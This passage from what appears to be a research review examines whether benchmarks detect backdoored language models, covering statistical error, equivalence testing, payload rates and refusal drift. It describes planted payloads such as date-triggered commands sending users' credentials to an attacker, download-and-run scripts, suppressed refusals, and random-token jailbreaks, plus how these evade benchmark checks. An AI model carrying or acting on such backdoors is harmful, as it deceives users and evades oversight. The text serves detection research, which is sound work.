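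The difference is indeed within the noise, but with 100 questions the noise is so large that this is weak evidence for their conclusion. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculation, which treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. If two models score *p*₁ and *p*₂ on *n* questions each, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

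For scores of 0.87 and 0.84 on 100 questions, the standard error is 0.050, or about 5 points. The 95% interval for the drop is the observed 3 points plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −7 to +13. The backdoored model could therefore be anywhere from 7 points better than the original to 13 points worse on questions of this kind. If it had truly lost 5 points, a test of this size would have shown a statistically significant difference only about one time in six.

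Fogel and colleagues' results give a sense of how noisy the scores are. The original model scored 90% with the trigger added to the questions, 3 points higher than without it. That rise is probably chance, because the trigger is a meaningless string to a model with no backdoor. The test is too small to tell whether a 3-point fall after planting a backdoor is also chance.

That interval treats the two runs as separate samples. A paired analysis can be more precise because both models answered the same questions, so those that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Kübler and colleagues show that the paired analysis depends only on the flips. If the two models are equally accurate, the variance of the difference between their scores is the flip rate divided by the number of questions.

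The totals of 87 and 84 limit the flip rate but don't determine it. At least 3 answers must have flipped, and at most 29, the number of mistakes the two models made between them. With 29 flips, the approximate 95% interval for the drop would be slightly wider than the unpaired one. With only 3, it would run from −0.3 to +6.3 points, so even then a loss of 6 points remains possible.

SQuAD contains several questions about each passage. Miller points out that a model that misreads a passage may get all of them wrong, so related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, another reading test. If many of the 100 questions shared passages, the interval could be too narrow.

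The number of questions needed for a precise result is large. For a 95% interval of plus or minus one point at 86% accuracy, the unpaired formula gives

*n* = 1.96² × 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 / 0.01² ≈ 9,250 questions per model

If the models answer the same questions and 6% of the answers flip, the calculation becomes

*n* = 1.96² × 0.06 / 0.01² ≈ 2,300 questions

Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, and recommends at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

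Large enough tests can detect very small losses. Using benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, Kübler and colleagues found that one way of compressing Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by 0.79 points. A drop like this would occur by chance about 0.002% of the time. On a larger model, with about 20,000 questions, they detected a loss of 0.3 points. Backdoor papers often dismiss losses of this size as negligible, but they can be real, even if they may well be unimportant in practice.

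Adding questions to a general test does little to help it detect a drop on a rare topic. Suppose grades on a ten-point scale vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2. A test made up entirely of prompts on the affected topic needs about 16 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point drop. If only 0.5% of the prompts are on that topic, the average drops by 0.01 points, and the same chance of detecting it requires about 627,000 prompts per model. The number of prompts needed grows by a factor of 1/*w*², where *w* is the share of prompts on the affected topic, which here is a factor of 40,000.

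### Showing that a difference is small

A statistically insignificant difference doesn't show that two models are equal, since any difference becomes insignificant if the test is short enough. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that the difference is small. Before running the test, the researcher sets a margin, the largest acceptable difference. The models count as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin, so a small, noisy test can no longer pass just because it failed to detect a difference.

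The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain that large. With the usual 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. For Fogel and colleagues' questions, the unpaired 90% interval runs from about −5 to +11 points. Their backdoored model would count as equivalent to the original only with a margin of more than 11 points, and few people would accept a difference that large as unchanged performance.

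A one-sided test, called a non-inferiority test, rules out a large loss of ability but allows any improvement. It suits the claim that a backdoored model is good enough to adopt. The claim that the model's clean behaviour is unchanged requires ruling out large changes in both directions, since a model that refuses far fewer or far more requests than before has changed.

A difference can be real and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a 10-point margin to test whether models do equally well in both languages. On part of the benchmark, a paired test found a significant gap for four of the 12 models, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points and all 12 models passed the equivalence test. A 10-point margin would be far too wide for a stealth claim, but stating the margin lets readers judge that for themselves.

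The margin has to be set before anyone sees the results, because afterward it can be chosen to fit them. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses a 3-point margin for compressed programming models and acknowledges that it was chosen after the data. This makes its findings of non-inferiority less convincing, even though 3 points is reasonable. Most developers state no margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had set a numerical limit in advance. Fogel and colleagues give no margin for their SQuAD check.

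Showing that two models are equivalent also takes more questions than many researchers might expect. For a 2-point margin on MMLU, Singh recommends 2,164 questions, assuming that 14% of answers flip and that the models are truly equal. This number is meant to give an 80% chance of passing, but it comes from a formula for a single one-sided test. Equivalence requires passing two one-sided tests, so the chance is only about 60%, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000 questions. The table shows what a one-point standard would require of a backdoored model.

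| Aim | Assumptions | Questions per model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval of ±1 point | Separate samples, 86% accuracy | 9,250 |
| 95% interval of ±1 point | Same questions, 6% flips | 2,300 |
| 80% chance of detecting a true one-point loss | Same questions, 6% flips | 4,700 |
| 80% chance of showing equivalence within ±1 point | Same questions, 6% flips, no true difference | 5,100 |

Passing such a test would be good evidence that the average had barely changed. It would not rule out offsetting flips or a large change on a rare topic, because either can leave the average inside the margin. Ruling those out requires separate limits on the flip rate and on the change in each relevant topic's score.

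### When the payload never appears

The same caution applies to the untriggered payload rate. Researchers often report this as zero, and the formula for the standard error then gives zero as well, as if the rate were known exactly. A more sensible limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a run of *n* prompts without a single payload became unlikely. If the true rate is *p* and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

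*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This approximation is the rule of three: after zero events in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

Fogel and colleagues tested one version of their backdoored model on 50 harmful requests without the trigger, and it complied with none. The true compliance rate on such requests could still be almost 6%. Another version, with a different trigger, complied with none of 115, which lowers the limit to 2.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no payload. At 0.1%, a model that received a million such prompts would still produce about a thousand payloads, and one might be enough for somebody to notice.

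The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Fogel and colleagues built a small companion model to study how the backdoor works. It produced the payload on 0.1% of ordinary inputs without the trigger, but on about 80% of inputs that contained the first five of the trigger's six tokens. As with the false triggers in ELBA-Bench, even a very large sample of ordinary inputs would probably miss this weakness.

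### Properties outside the score

More questions can reduce noise, and better-chosen questions can reduce dilution, but neither helps if the scoring rule ignores the property that changed. Suppose poisoning makes every reply colder in tone without affecting whether the rule marks it correct. Every question then gets the same score as before, so the average doesn't change and there are no flips. The backdoored model would pass an equivalence test with any margin, and adding questions would strengthen the evidence that the scores are equal without helping to detect the change in tone.

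The SQuAD check is small, and its scoring can also miss changes in how a model answers. Each model could write up to 96 tokens, and a reply counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it. A model that had begun to hedge every answer or pad it with irrelevant detail could have kept the same score, even if the check had used 100,000 questions instead of 100.

*Exact on Paper* (2026) cites another example from compression. A model keeps intermediate results in a cache while writing, and Xu and colleagues found that storing this cache less precisely can remove the model's refusals while hardly changing its perplexity. Measuring perplexity on more text would not have shown that the model had stopped refusing.

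A different scoring rule can also change a score when the model's behaviour stays the same. Singh rescored one model's written answers to the GSM8K problems, changing only the filter that extracts the final number from each answer, and accuracy went from 23.2% to 56.6%. This was one model on one test, but the gap was larger than any effect of compression in the same study.

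## Do general benchmarks tell poisoned models from matched clean ones?

An unchanged benchmark score can hide a large change in behaviour, but this doesn't mean real backdoors cause such a change. Running the same benchmarks on backdoored models and their matched clean models tests this directly. Three groups did this in 2026 and reached different conclusions. Hughes and colleagues concluded that a truthfulness benchmark can reveal tampering. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, concluded that benchmarks cannot separate poisoned models from clean ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that tests of ability on clean inputs show no sign of a backdoor. The groups' scores disagree less than their conclusions, and none of the three papers shows how much clean models differ from one another.

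### A truthfulness score that moves

Hughes and colleagues built their collection of backdoored models from six Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They planted four kinds of payload. Refusal suppression makes the model comply with harmful requests, sentiment steering makes its answers strongly negative, and safety misclassification makes it label unsafe messages as safe. Entity steering makes it write negatively about one famous person whenever a prompt concerns him, so the topic is the trigger. The other triggers range from a single added word to a slangy writing style.

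The training data for each backdoor has three parts. The poisoned examples pair requests containing the trigger with the payload. The second part repeats those requests without the trigger and gives normal answers, which teaches the model to produce the payload only when the trigger is present. The third part is ordinary instructions meant to preserve general ability.

They then ran ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA on the backdoored models and their matched clean models. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids answers based on common misconceptions. For every payload, average accuracy over the four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the clean fine-tune's. Scores on ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande also changed little individually, but TruthfulQA scores changed by up to about 10 points,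 falling in models with suppressed refusals and rising in those with sentiment or entity steering.

The average alone would not have revealed this, because a 10-point change on one of four benchmarks moves it by only 2.5 points.

Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the shift. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 2.5 points. A 10-point gap is at least four standard errors, and chance would rarely produce one even in a hundred comparisons.

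Differences between training runs are harder to rule out. The paper doesn't report how many random seeds were used, and two clean models trained with different seeds might also differ by several points. Backdoored models that differ only in their trigger have the same clean data, so several may share one control. If that control happened to score low on TruthfulQA, every backdoored model compared with it would seem to have improved.

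The split by payload is some evidence against chance, since random variation between runs should push scores both ways for every payload. But in a blog post about an earlier version of the work, Hughes and colleagues report swings from about −7.5 to +10 points across both refusal and sentiment payloads. The split may therefore hold only on average, with many exceptions.

If the difference in TruthfulQA scores is real, it may reflect tone more than truthfulness. Many correct answers on TruthfulQA deny a popular belief. A model that has learned to be negative might prefer denials, while one that has learned to go along with harmful requests might accept more false premises. Hughes and colleagues do not test this explanation, which would require comparing results on individual questions.

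They conclude from the shift that a defender can watch for an abnormal TruthfulQA score even when average ability looks intact. But they measured the shift against a matched clean model, which the defender in their threat model doesn't have and can't build without the training data. Without that control, the defender can't tell whether a score of 55% is a 10-point fall, a 10-point rise or no change.

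Ordinary fine-tuning also changes TruthfulQA scores, which limits what a defender can learn by comparing the suspect model with its public base model. Pallakonda and colleagues found that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on clean data lowered its score from 67.0% to 55.3%, a drop of 11.7 points. The poisoned version scored 55.6%. A threshold of 10 points below the base model would have flagged both versions. Their smaller model lost 5.0 points when fine-tuned on clean data and 8.5 when poisoned, so the same threshold would have flagged neither version.

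With sentiment or entity steering, the benchmark score tends to rise, which most people would take as an improvement. To catch these backdoors, a defender would have to treat unusually good results as suspicious too, which would produce more false alarms.

TruthfulQA could be more useful to a company that trained the model itself and still has the data. The company could retrain the model without a suspect batch and compare the results. This use is realistic, but Hughes and colleagues set out to study a different situation.

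Their blog post makes the more modest claim that simple fine-tuning fails to confine its effects to prompts with the trigger. The benchmark results support this claim much better, if repeated runs show the same shift. Other results in the collection also support it, since some of the models with suppressed refusals comply with many harmful requests that lack the trigger.

### Similar averages, different scores

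Pallakonda and colleagues studied agent models that run commands on a user's computer. Their backdoor adds a command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker, but only when the system date is in 2026. The model still runs the command the user needs, and its reply doesn't mention the extra one. On triggered requests, the model added the extra command at least 99.6% of the time.

They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 3,181 clean conversations and 3,181 poisoned copies. Each copy differs from its original only in the date and the added command with its result. The matched clean model of each size trained only on the clean conversations. They also trained each poisoned model with two versions of reinforcement learning, which made three poisoned models per size.

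All the models were then tested on 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, tool use and safety. The table gives the overall average and five individual scores. The poisoned model's scores are from before reinforcement learning. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, XSTest partly tests whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

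| Score (%) | 4B base | 4B clean | 4B poisoned | 8B base | 8B clean | 8B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 benchmarks | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| XSTest | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| BBQ | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| HellaSwag | 65.6 | 67.3 | 56.6 | 74.3 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
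| LiveCodeBench | 34.3 | 11.1 | 30.0 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 |

The poisoned 4B model scored 6.6 points below its base model on average, and the versions with reinforcement learning scored 6.5 and 5.9 points below. The clean model lost 7.2 points, slightly more than any of the poisoned models, so fine-tuning alone could account for the loss.

The loss still weakens the claim that a poisoned model would look normal to users. Pallakonda and colleagues assume that users choose models by their benchmark scores, and such a user would compare a new model with the base model or its rivals. The 4B recipe clearly lowered scores, even with clean data. On ARC-Challenge, the harder half of ARC, the clean model fell from 88.7% to 63.3% and the poisoned model to 58.5%, so a careful user might reject either one. At 8B, the poisoned models' averages ranged from 0.1 points below the base model to 0.6 above,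 so they would easily pass this check.

Pallakonda and colleagues found no pattern in the safety benchmark scores that could identify the poisoned models. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned and clean models' scores differed by 0.3 points at 8B and 3.5 points at 4B. Every poisoned model scored higher on XSTest than the clean model of the same size, whereas a model with damaged alignment should score lower. The only large gap at 8B was on BBQ, where the poisoned model scored 7.7 points lower. The researchers say they cannot separate this gap from seed variance because they trained only one clean model of each size.

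This caution is right, but it applies equally to their broader conclusion that outside the trigger "the poisoned model is the clean model" and the backdoor leaves no trace on standard benchmarks. One control is too few to show that the poison had no effect, just as it is too few to blame the BBQ gap on the poison.

The two models' individual scores differ much more than their averages. At 4B, the poisoned model scored 10.7 points lower than the clean one on HellaSwag and 6.3 points lower on MMLU, but 18.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 8.8 points higher on CodeElo, another programming test. Across all 18 benchmarks, the typical gap in either direction was 4.5 points, but the gains and losses almost cancelled, so the averages differed by 0.6 points. At 8B, the typical gap was 2.3 points and the averages again differed by 0.6.

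Several of these gaps are too large to come from the choice of questions. The standard error of the difference is only about 0.7 points on HellaSwag, which has 10,042 questions, and about 4 points even on LiveCodeBench, which has only 175 problems. It is still unclear whether the poison caused these gaps or whether two clean runs would have differed as much.

Comparing the two model sizes gives a rough check, because if poisoning had consistent effects, each benchmark should move in the same direction at both sizes. Of the 16 benchmarks with a nonzero gap at both sizes, 11 did, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is too weak to show a consistent effect, though HellaSwag's clear drop at both sizes is suggestive. The models with reinforcement learning show almost the same drops, but they add little evidence because each started from the same poisoned fine-tune.

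The clean model also had less training. Pallakonda and colleagues trained both models for the same number of passes through their data, so the clean model took 200 steps and the poisoned model, with twice as many examples, took 398. The large gap on LiveCodeBench may result more from this difference than from the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning reduced the 4B model's score from 34.3% to 11.1%, while the poisoned model scored 30.0%. Longer training might have repaired some of the damage done early in fine-tuning, or the clean run might have gone badly.

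They recognised the difference in training length when they compared the models' weights, and repeated that comparison with a poisoned model saved at step 199. Its weights had still moved further from the base model than the clean model's had. They report no benchmark scores for the step-199 model, so the effect of longer training on the scores is unknown. A control trained on twice as many clean conversations would have been even better.

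### What a silent payload leaves open

Hu and colleagues introduced the poison much earlier in training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that writes shell commands, first by fine-tuning on examples, then by training on human preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning. The trigger is either a rare string of characters or an ordinary file path that contains a particular company's name. The payload is a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

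For each model size, they trained one control model through the same stages without any poison. Right after the initial training, they compared the models on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande. At every size, the poisoned models' average score was within one point of the clean model's. At 4B, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model scored 58.3%. The figure for the poisoned models is an average of 12 runs, covering two triggers, two ways of writing the poisoned documents and three random seeds.

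After each later stage, they gave the models 300 requests for shell commands. At the end of training, the 4B models with the more effective kind of poison started the command correctly 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. The smaller models showed the same pattern. With 300 requests, a single model's score for starting the command correctly has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so these differences could be due to chance, but the test could also miss a real loss of a few points.

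The payload almost never appeared without the trigger. On the 300 ordinary requests, the poisoned agents produced it in 0.0% of samples after every later stage. On trigger-free versions of the attack prompts, the highest rate was 0.06%. An agent may get many chances to make a mistake, so Hu and colleagues also sampled 32 replies per prompt. In the worst case, at least one reply contained the payload for 1.0% of the trigger-free prompts. The clean models never produced it, with or without the trigger.

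This is good evidence that the payload depends on the trigger. It is much weaker evidence that the models behave normally on clean inputs, as the paper's abstract states. For a given prompt, let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that the poisoned and clean models assign to possible replies. A standard measure of how different the models are is

distance(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| over all sets of replies *A*

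The payload rate measures how often a model's replies contain the payload. If two models almost never produce it, their payload rates are nearly equal. Their other replies can still differ by any amount, so two models with a payload rate of exactly zero could have no replies in common.

In this study, a reply counted as the payload only if it used a particular program to fetch the attacker's own address and passed the result to the shell. This check would miss it if the poisoned documents had made a model slightly more willing to download and run scripts from other sites. That change would be dangerous in an agent, and it would be a fairly natural side effect of training on thousands of documents that present such commands as routine. The check would also miss a change in how often the agent deletes files without asking.

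The ability scores have similar gaps. One covers only the start of the command. The other requires an exact match, which both the poisoned and the clean models fail to produce on about 88% of requests, so two models could write quite different commands on all of those requests and still get the same score. Comparing the commands directly would reveal more, for example by counting how often each model's commands access the network or request administrator rights.

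Hu and colleagues' narrower conclusion, that a capability evaluation shows no sign of the backdoor, fits their results well. Someone choosing between these agents by ability would have no reason to avoid the poisoned one.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks. Hu and colleagues did not run TruthfulQA, the only benchmark on which Hughes and colleagues found a clear change. Pallakonda and colleagues ran it and found smaller shifts, but their HellaSwag scores changed by 4.7 and 10.7 points, whereas those of Hughes and colleagues barely changed. The Hughes and Pallakonda groups both found large differences from the clean model on individual benchmarks. One group took these as a sign of tampering, while the other emphasised that its averages were stable and that it had not repeated its runs.

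The type of payload could explain the results on TruthfulQA. Suppressing refusals or making answers negative changes a whole reply, and training on such replies could easily affect how a model handles a misleading question. In SilentCall, a poisoned conversation differs from a clean one only in the date and an extra command, so the model learns mostly the same ordinary behaviour from both.

Hughes and colleagues have models with a safety misclassification payload that could test this explanation. This payload changes a single word, from "unsafe" to "safe", so it should affect TruthfulQA less than the payloads that change whole answers. But the researchers plot individual benchmark scores only for the other three payloads.

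In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to insert a chosen name, year, animal or place into poems and stories, with no trigger apart from the task itself. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge moved up or down by 1.0 point on average, and by 3.4 points at most. This indirectly supports the idea that narrow payloads have small side effects, but the training sets contained only 10 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones, and having so few poisoned examples could explain the result equally well.

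They also compared the poisoned models with the original models, even though they count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's quality is similar to that of a model trained on clean data alone. Their figures therefore include any effect of fine-tuning itself.

The type of payload doesn't explain every difference in scores. A single added command seems unlikely to have caused a 10.7-point drop on HellaSwag. Differences in training length or an unusual clean run are at least as plausible as explanations.

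Clean paired data might also matter, because it shows the model when not to produce the payload. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to plant a backdoor on its own but succeed when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Without the clean examples, every example contains both the trigger and the payload, so the model cannot learn whether the payload goes with the trigger or with the task in general. Similarly, Pallakonda and colleagues found that models trained on more poisoned than clean conversations often produced the payload without the trigger.

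It is less clear that paired data explains the difference between the studies. Pallakonda and colleagues used more clean pairs (3,181, against fewer than a thousand for each payload in ToxScreen), but fewer relative to the amount of poison. They had one clean conversation for each poisoned one, whereas some runs by Hughes and colleagues had about five clean pairs for each poisoned example. If this ratio determines how well a model confines its changes, SilentCall should show the larger side effects, which it does on HellaSwag but not on TruthfulQA. Clean pairs also mostly teach a model when to produce the payload, and may do little to prevent changes on subjects they don't cover.

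The scoring method is another likely cause. Pallakonda and colleagues let the models write full answers and used another language model to grade most of them, because fine-tuning had changed how the models presented their answers. When they required a strict answer format instead, scores on several benchmarks fell by 5 to 40 points after fine-tuning, while the grading model's scores stayed stable.

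Hughes and colleagues probably scored fixed options by likelihood, since their clean Llama-3.1-8B gets about 55% on ARC and 78% on HellaSwag, which is typical of that method. The Qwen model of the same size got 91.8% on ARC-Challenge by writing its answers. When TruthfulQA is scored by likelihood, a small change in tone could alter how the model ranks two fixed statements, even if it would still write the correct answer. The two groups may therefore have measured different things under the same name. Scoring the same models with both methods would settle this without any new training.

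Random variation between training runs could account for much of what remains. Suppose that scores on a benchmark vary between runs with a standard deviation of *σ*, for poisoned and clean models alike. If a researcher trains *m* poisoned models and *k* clean ones, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

*σ* × √(1/*m* + 1/*k*)

With one model of each kind, as in SilentCall, this is 1.41*σ*. If *σ* were 3 points, a gap would have to exceed 8.3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The 7.7-point gap on BBQ would not be significant, but the gaps on HellaSwag and LiveCodeBench at 4B would be. However, the study made 36 such comparisons, so about two should be significant by chance. *σ* is unknown and probably varies between benchmarks.

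Adding only poisoned models has a limited effect on the standard error. The first comparison by Hu and colleagues used 12 poisoned runs and one clean run, which gives a standard error of 1.04*σ* because the variation of the single clean run is not averaged out. Five runs of each kind would lower it to 0.63*σ* with ten models instead of 13.

The random seed clearly affected how often the backdoors worked. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same data, and attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7% even though the final training losses were nearly identical. Hu and colleagues tested one set of 4B models right after initial training. The share of triggered prompts that produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, depending on the seed. Benchmark scores may vary much less, but neither paper reports how much they vary between clean runs.

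Testing this would take little compute for fine-tuned models of this size. According to Pallakonda and colleagues' figures, training one more clean model would take about two GPU-hours, and running all 18 benchmarks on it would take about eight. Four more clean models at one size would therefore take about 40 GPU-hours, compared with up to 270 for their 161 runs testing how much poison a backdoor needs.

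## Do refusals change when the trigger is absent?

Attackers often use a backdoor to switch off a model's refusals. The poisoning could also weaken refusals when the trigger is absent, and general benchmarks would barely show this. BackdoorLLM and ToxScreen both report how often their backdoored models comply with harmful requests that lack the trigger. Some of these rates are high, but neither paper lists the rates for matched clean models, so it is hard to tell how much of the compliance comes from the poisoning.

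### Two directions of change

A poisoned model may start to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. It may also start to refuse harmless requests, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. If *h* is the share of harmful requests that a model answers and *r* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, refusal drift consists of two differences from the matched clean model:

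change in harmful compliance = *h*(backdoored) − *h*(clean)

change in over-refusal = *r*(backdoored) − *r*(clean)

If poisoning makes a model more cautious, *h* falls and *r* rises. The reverse happens if it makes the model more permissive. Both can rise together if the model becomes worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers need both measurements because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe by *h* alone.

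General benchmarks can miss changes in what a model refuses. MMLU, GSM8K and MT-Bench include almost no harmful requests, so a model could become far more willing to answer them without its score changing. A model that began to refuse many ordinary questions would lose points on any test with written answers. But if it refused only harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, its score would barely change, because these benchmarks contain few such questions.

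Refusals are worth checking even when the backdoor's payload is unrelated to safety. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) studied a backdoor that changes the sentiment of a model's answers. They took the average difference in the model's internal activations between triggered and ordinary responses, and found that it overlapped substantially with the activation patterns that control refusals. When they removed this difference from the weights, the backdoor weakened, but the model also gave more harmful answers. This suggests that the two behaviours overlap enough inside the model for a change in one to affect the other, though it doesn't prove that planting the backdoor had changed refusals on clean inputs.

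### Harmful compliance in BackdoorLLM

Li and colleagues tested five ways of poisoning four chat models to make them comply with harmful requests. The requests came from AdvBench, a public set of harmful instructions. With the trigger, the backdoored models complied with 79% to 96% of the requests. The table shows how often they complied without it.

| Model | Original model (%) | After each of five attacks, no trigger (%) |
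|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21 | 27–38 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 11 | 9–12 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34 | 32–38 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84 | 51–62 |

When the trigger was absent, compliance rose after every attack on the smaller Llama-2 model and barely changed on the larger one. On Mistral it fell by 23 to 33 points, so the poisoned model was much safer than the original.

However, the comparison is with the original chat model, so it cannot show whether the poison raised or lowered compliance. In the example that Li and colleagues describe, the training set paired 400 harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful replies, and 400 harmful requests without the trigger with refusals. The original Mistral complied with most harmful requests, so training on 400 refusals could easily have made it more cautious. The control needed is a matched clean model, trained on those refusals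 without the harmful replies. If that model complied with 20% of the test requests, the poison would have raised Mistral's compliance by 31 to 42 points, even though the comparison with the original model shows a large fall.

The rise on Llama-2-7B is more suggestive. Training on refusals should have reduced compliance, but compliance increased after all five attacks. The poison is a plausible cause, although the five results are not fully independent because they all use the same baseline.

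That baseline may also be very imprecise. Li and colleagues describe a test set of 120 requests, but no count out of 120 gives the original model's rate of 21.05%. That rate equals 4 out of 19, so the number of requests scored was a multiple of 19, at most 114 and possibly only 19. Several of the poisoned models' rates match counts out of 99. The largest rise, 17 points, is between 1.6 and 2.8 standard errors, depending on the size of the baseline sample, so a rise that large could be either fairly likely or fairly unlikely to occur by chance.

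Another experiment in the same paper gives very different baselines. Its attack steers the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights, so the model should behave like the original when the trigger is absent. The untriggered rates for AdvBench requests were 28% for Llama-2-13B and 68% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 11% and 34% in the main experiment. These gaps are at least as large as any rise in the table, which suggests that the choice of prompts or scoring method can affect the rates as much as the poison does.

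BackdoorLLM provides less evidence on over-refusal. Without the trigger, its models with refusal backdoors gave the planted refusal to between 0% and 3.5% of 200 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. This is good evidence that the models still do ordinary tasks, but few such tasks sound dangerous enough to test a model's caution. Kim and colleagues report that BackdoorLLM's targeted-refusal data often cause refusals without the trigger, so a poisoned model's refusals of harmful requests may come partly from the backdoor. Such a model could look safer on a standard safety test than it did before the attack.

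### Leakage and random tokens in ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues report how often six models with refusal-suppressing backdoors complied with harmful requests when the trigger was absent. For the strongest backdoor in each model, the rate was 45% on Gemma-3-12B, 23% on Llama-3.1-8B, 13% and 11% on the two smallest models, and at most 1% on OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.3-70B. A backdoor can therefore work even if the model rarely complies without the trigger. The OLMo model, for example, complied with 64% of harmful requests with the trigger and 1% without it.

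Hughes and colleagues describe the 8B and 12B models as "already partly leaking" and say that elsewhere the untriggered rates stay close to those of a clean model. They trained the matched clean models needed to check this, but their table lists rates only for the backdoored models. The clean models' results appear as points in a plot, so a reader cannot subtract one rate from the other. The backdoored Gemma model complied with 45% of the requests. The poison would account for 40 points of that rate if the clean Gemma model complied with 5%, but only 10 points if it complied with 35%.

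The lower figure for the clean model seems more likely. Both the clean and backdoored models were trained on examples of refusing harmful requests without the trigger. A model that still answers nearly half of such requests after this training has probably learned something from the poisoned examples that it also applies when the trigger is absent. Hughes and colleagues add that a company would probably reject a model that answers so many, so for these two models the backdoor fails even the weakest test of stealth if the company tests refusals.

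More surprisingly, they found while searching for triggers that almost any stray word could act as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply despite its safety training. They took about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each one where the trigger would normally go in about 150 prompts, and recorded how often the payload appeared. On Llama-3.1-8B with suppressed refusals, half of the tokens other than the trigger made the model comply with at least 53% of the harmful requests.

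This is well above the 23% rate for harmful requests with nothing added, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the search used a classifier that detects refusals, while the 23% comes from one that detects harmful content. A vague or confused reply could count as compliance under the first classifier but not the second.

The weakness may come from the training data, which contained harmful requests with the trigger and harmful requests with nothing added, but apparently none with a different word in the trigger's place. A model trained on these examples could learn to comply whenever a request contains something odd, because that rule fits them as well as the intended rule does. Adding training examples that refuse harmful requests with other stray words would test this explanation.

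A backdoor that makes Qwen3-4B label unsafe messages as safe had a more extreme version of the same fault, with 97% of the random tokens flipping the label. Without an added token, the strongest backdoor of this type on that model mislabelled only 1% of unsafe messages. A researcher who measured the untriggered payload rate on normally worded prompts would have found almost nothing wrong.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is anomalous, and that a defender can treat the weakness as a warning even without finding the trigger. The argument depends on clean models resisting the same tokens. A defender without a matched clean model can run the search on the public base model, but ordinary fine-tuning might also make a model easier to jailbreak.

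### What ordinary fine-tuning does to refusals

Several studies have found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that common, benign datasets could reduce the safety of chat models, though less than harmful data did. Newer results are largely consistent with this. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K's mathematics problems alone caused "substantial safety degradation" in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kaplan reports that refusals on Llama 3.1 8B fell by 19 points after training on correct medical advice, which is slightly more than the biggest rise in compliance in BackdoorLLM.

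The size of the effect varies widely with the data. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe the damage from existing benign datasets as comparatively modest in their tests. But they found that training a model to answer harmless requests it would have refused can make it answer harmful ones, if it learns to refuse less in general. In one comparison, two training sets with the same harmless answers and nearly the same initial refusal rate led to harmful compliance rates of 5% and 69%. They trained only one model on each set, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. *DataShield* (2026) starts from a similar idea and tries to identify harmful influences in a benign dataset before training by measuring which examples push the model's activations towards compliance.

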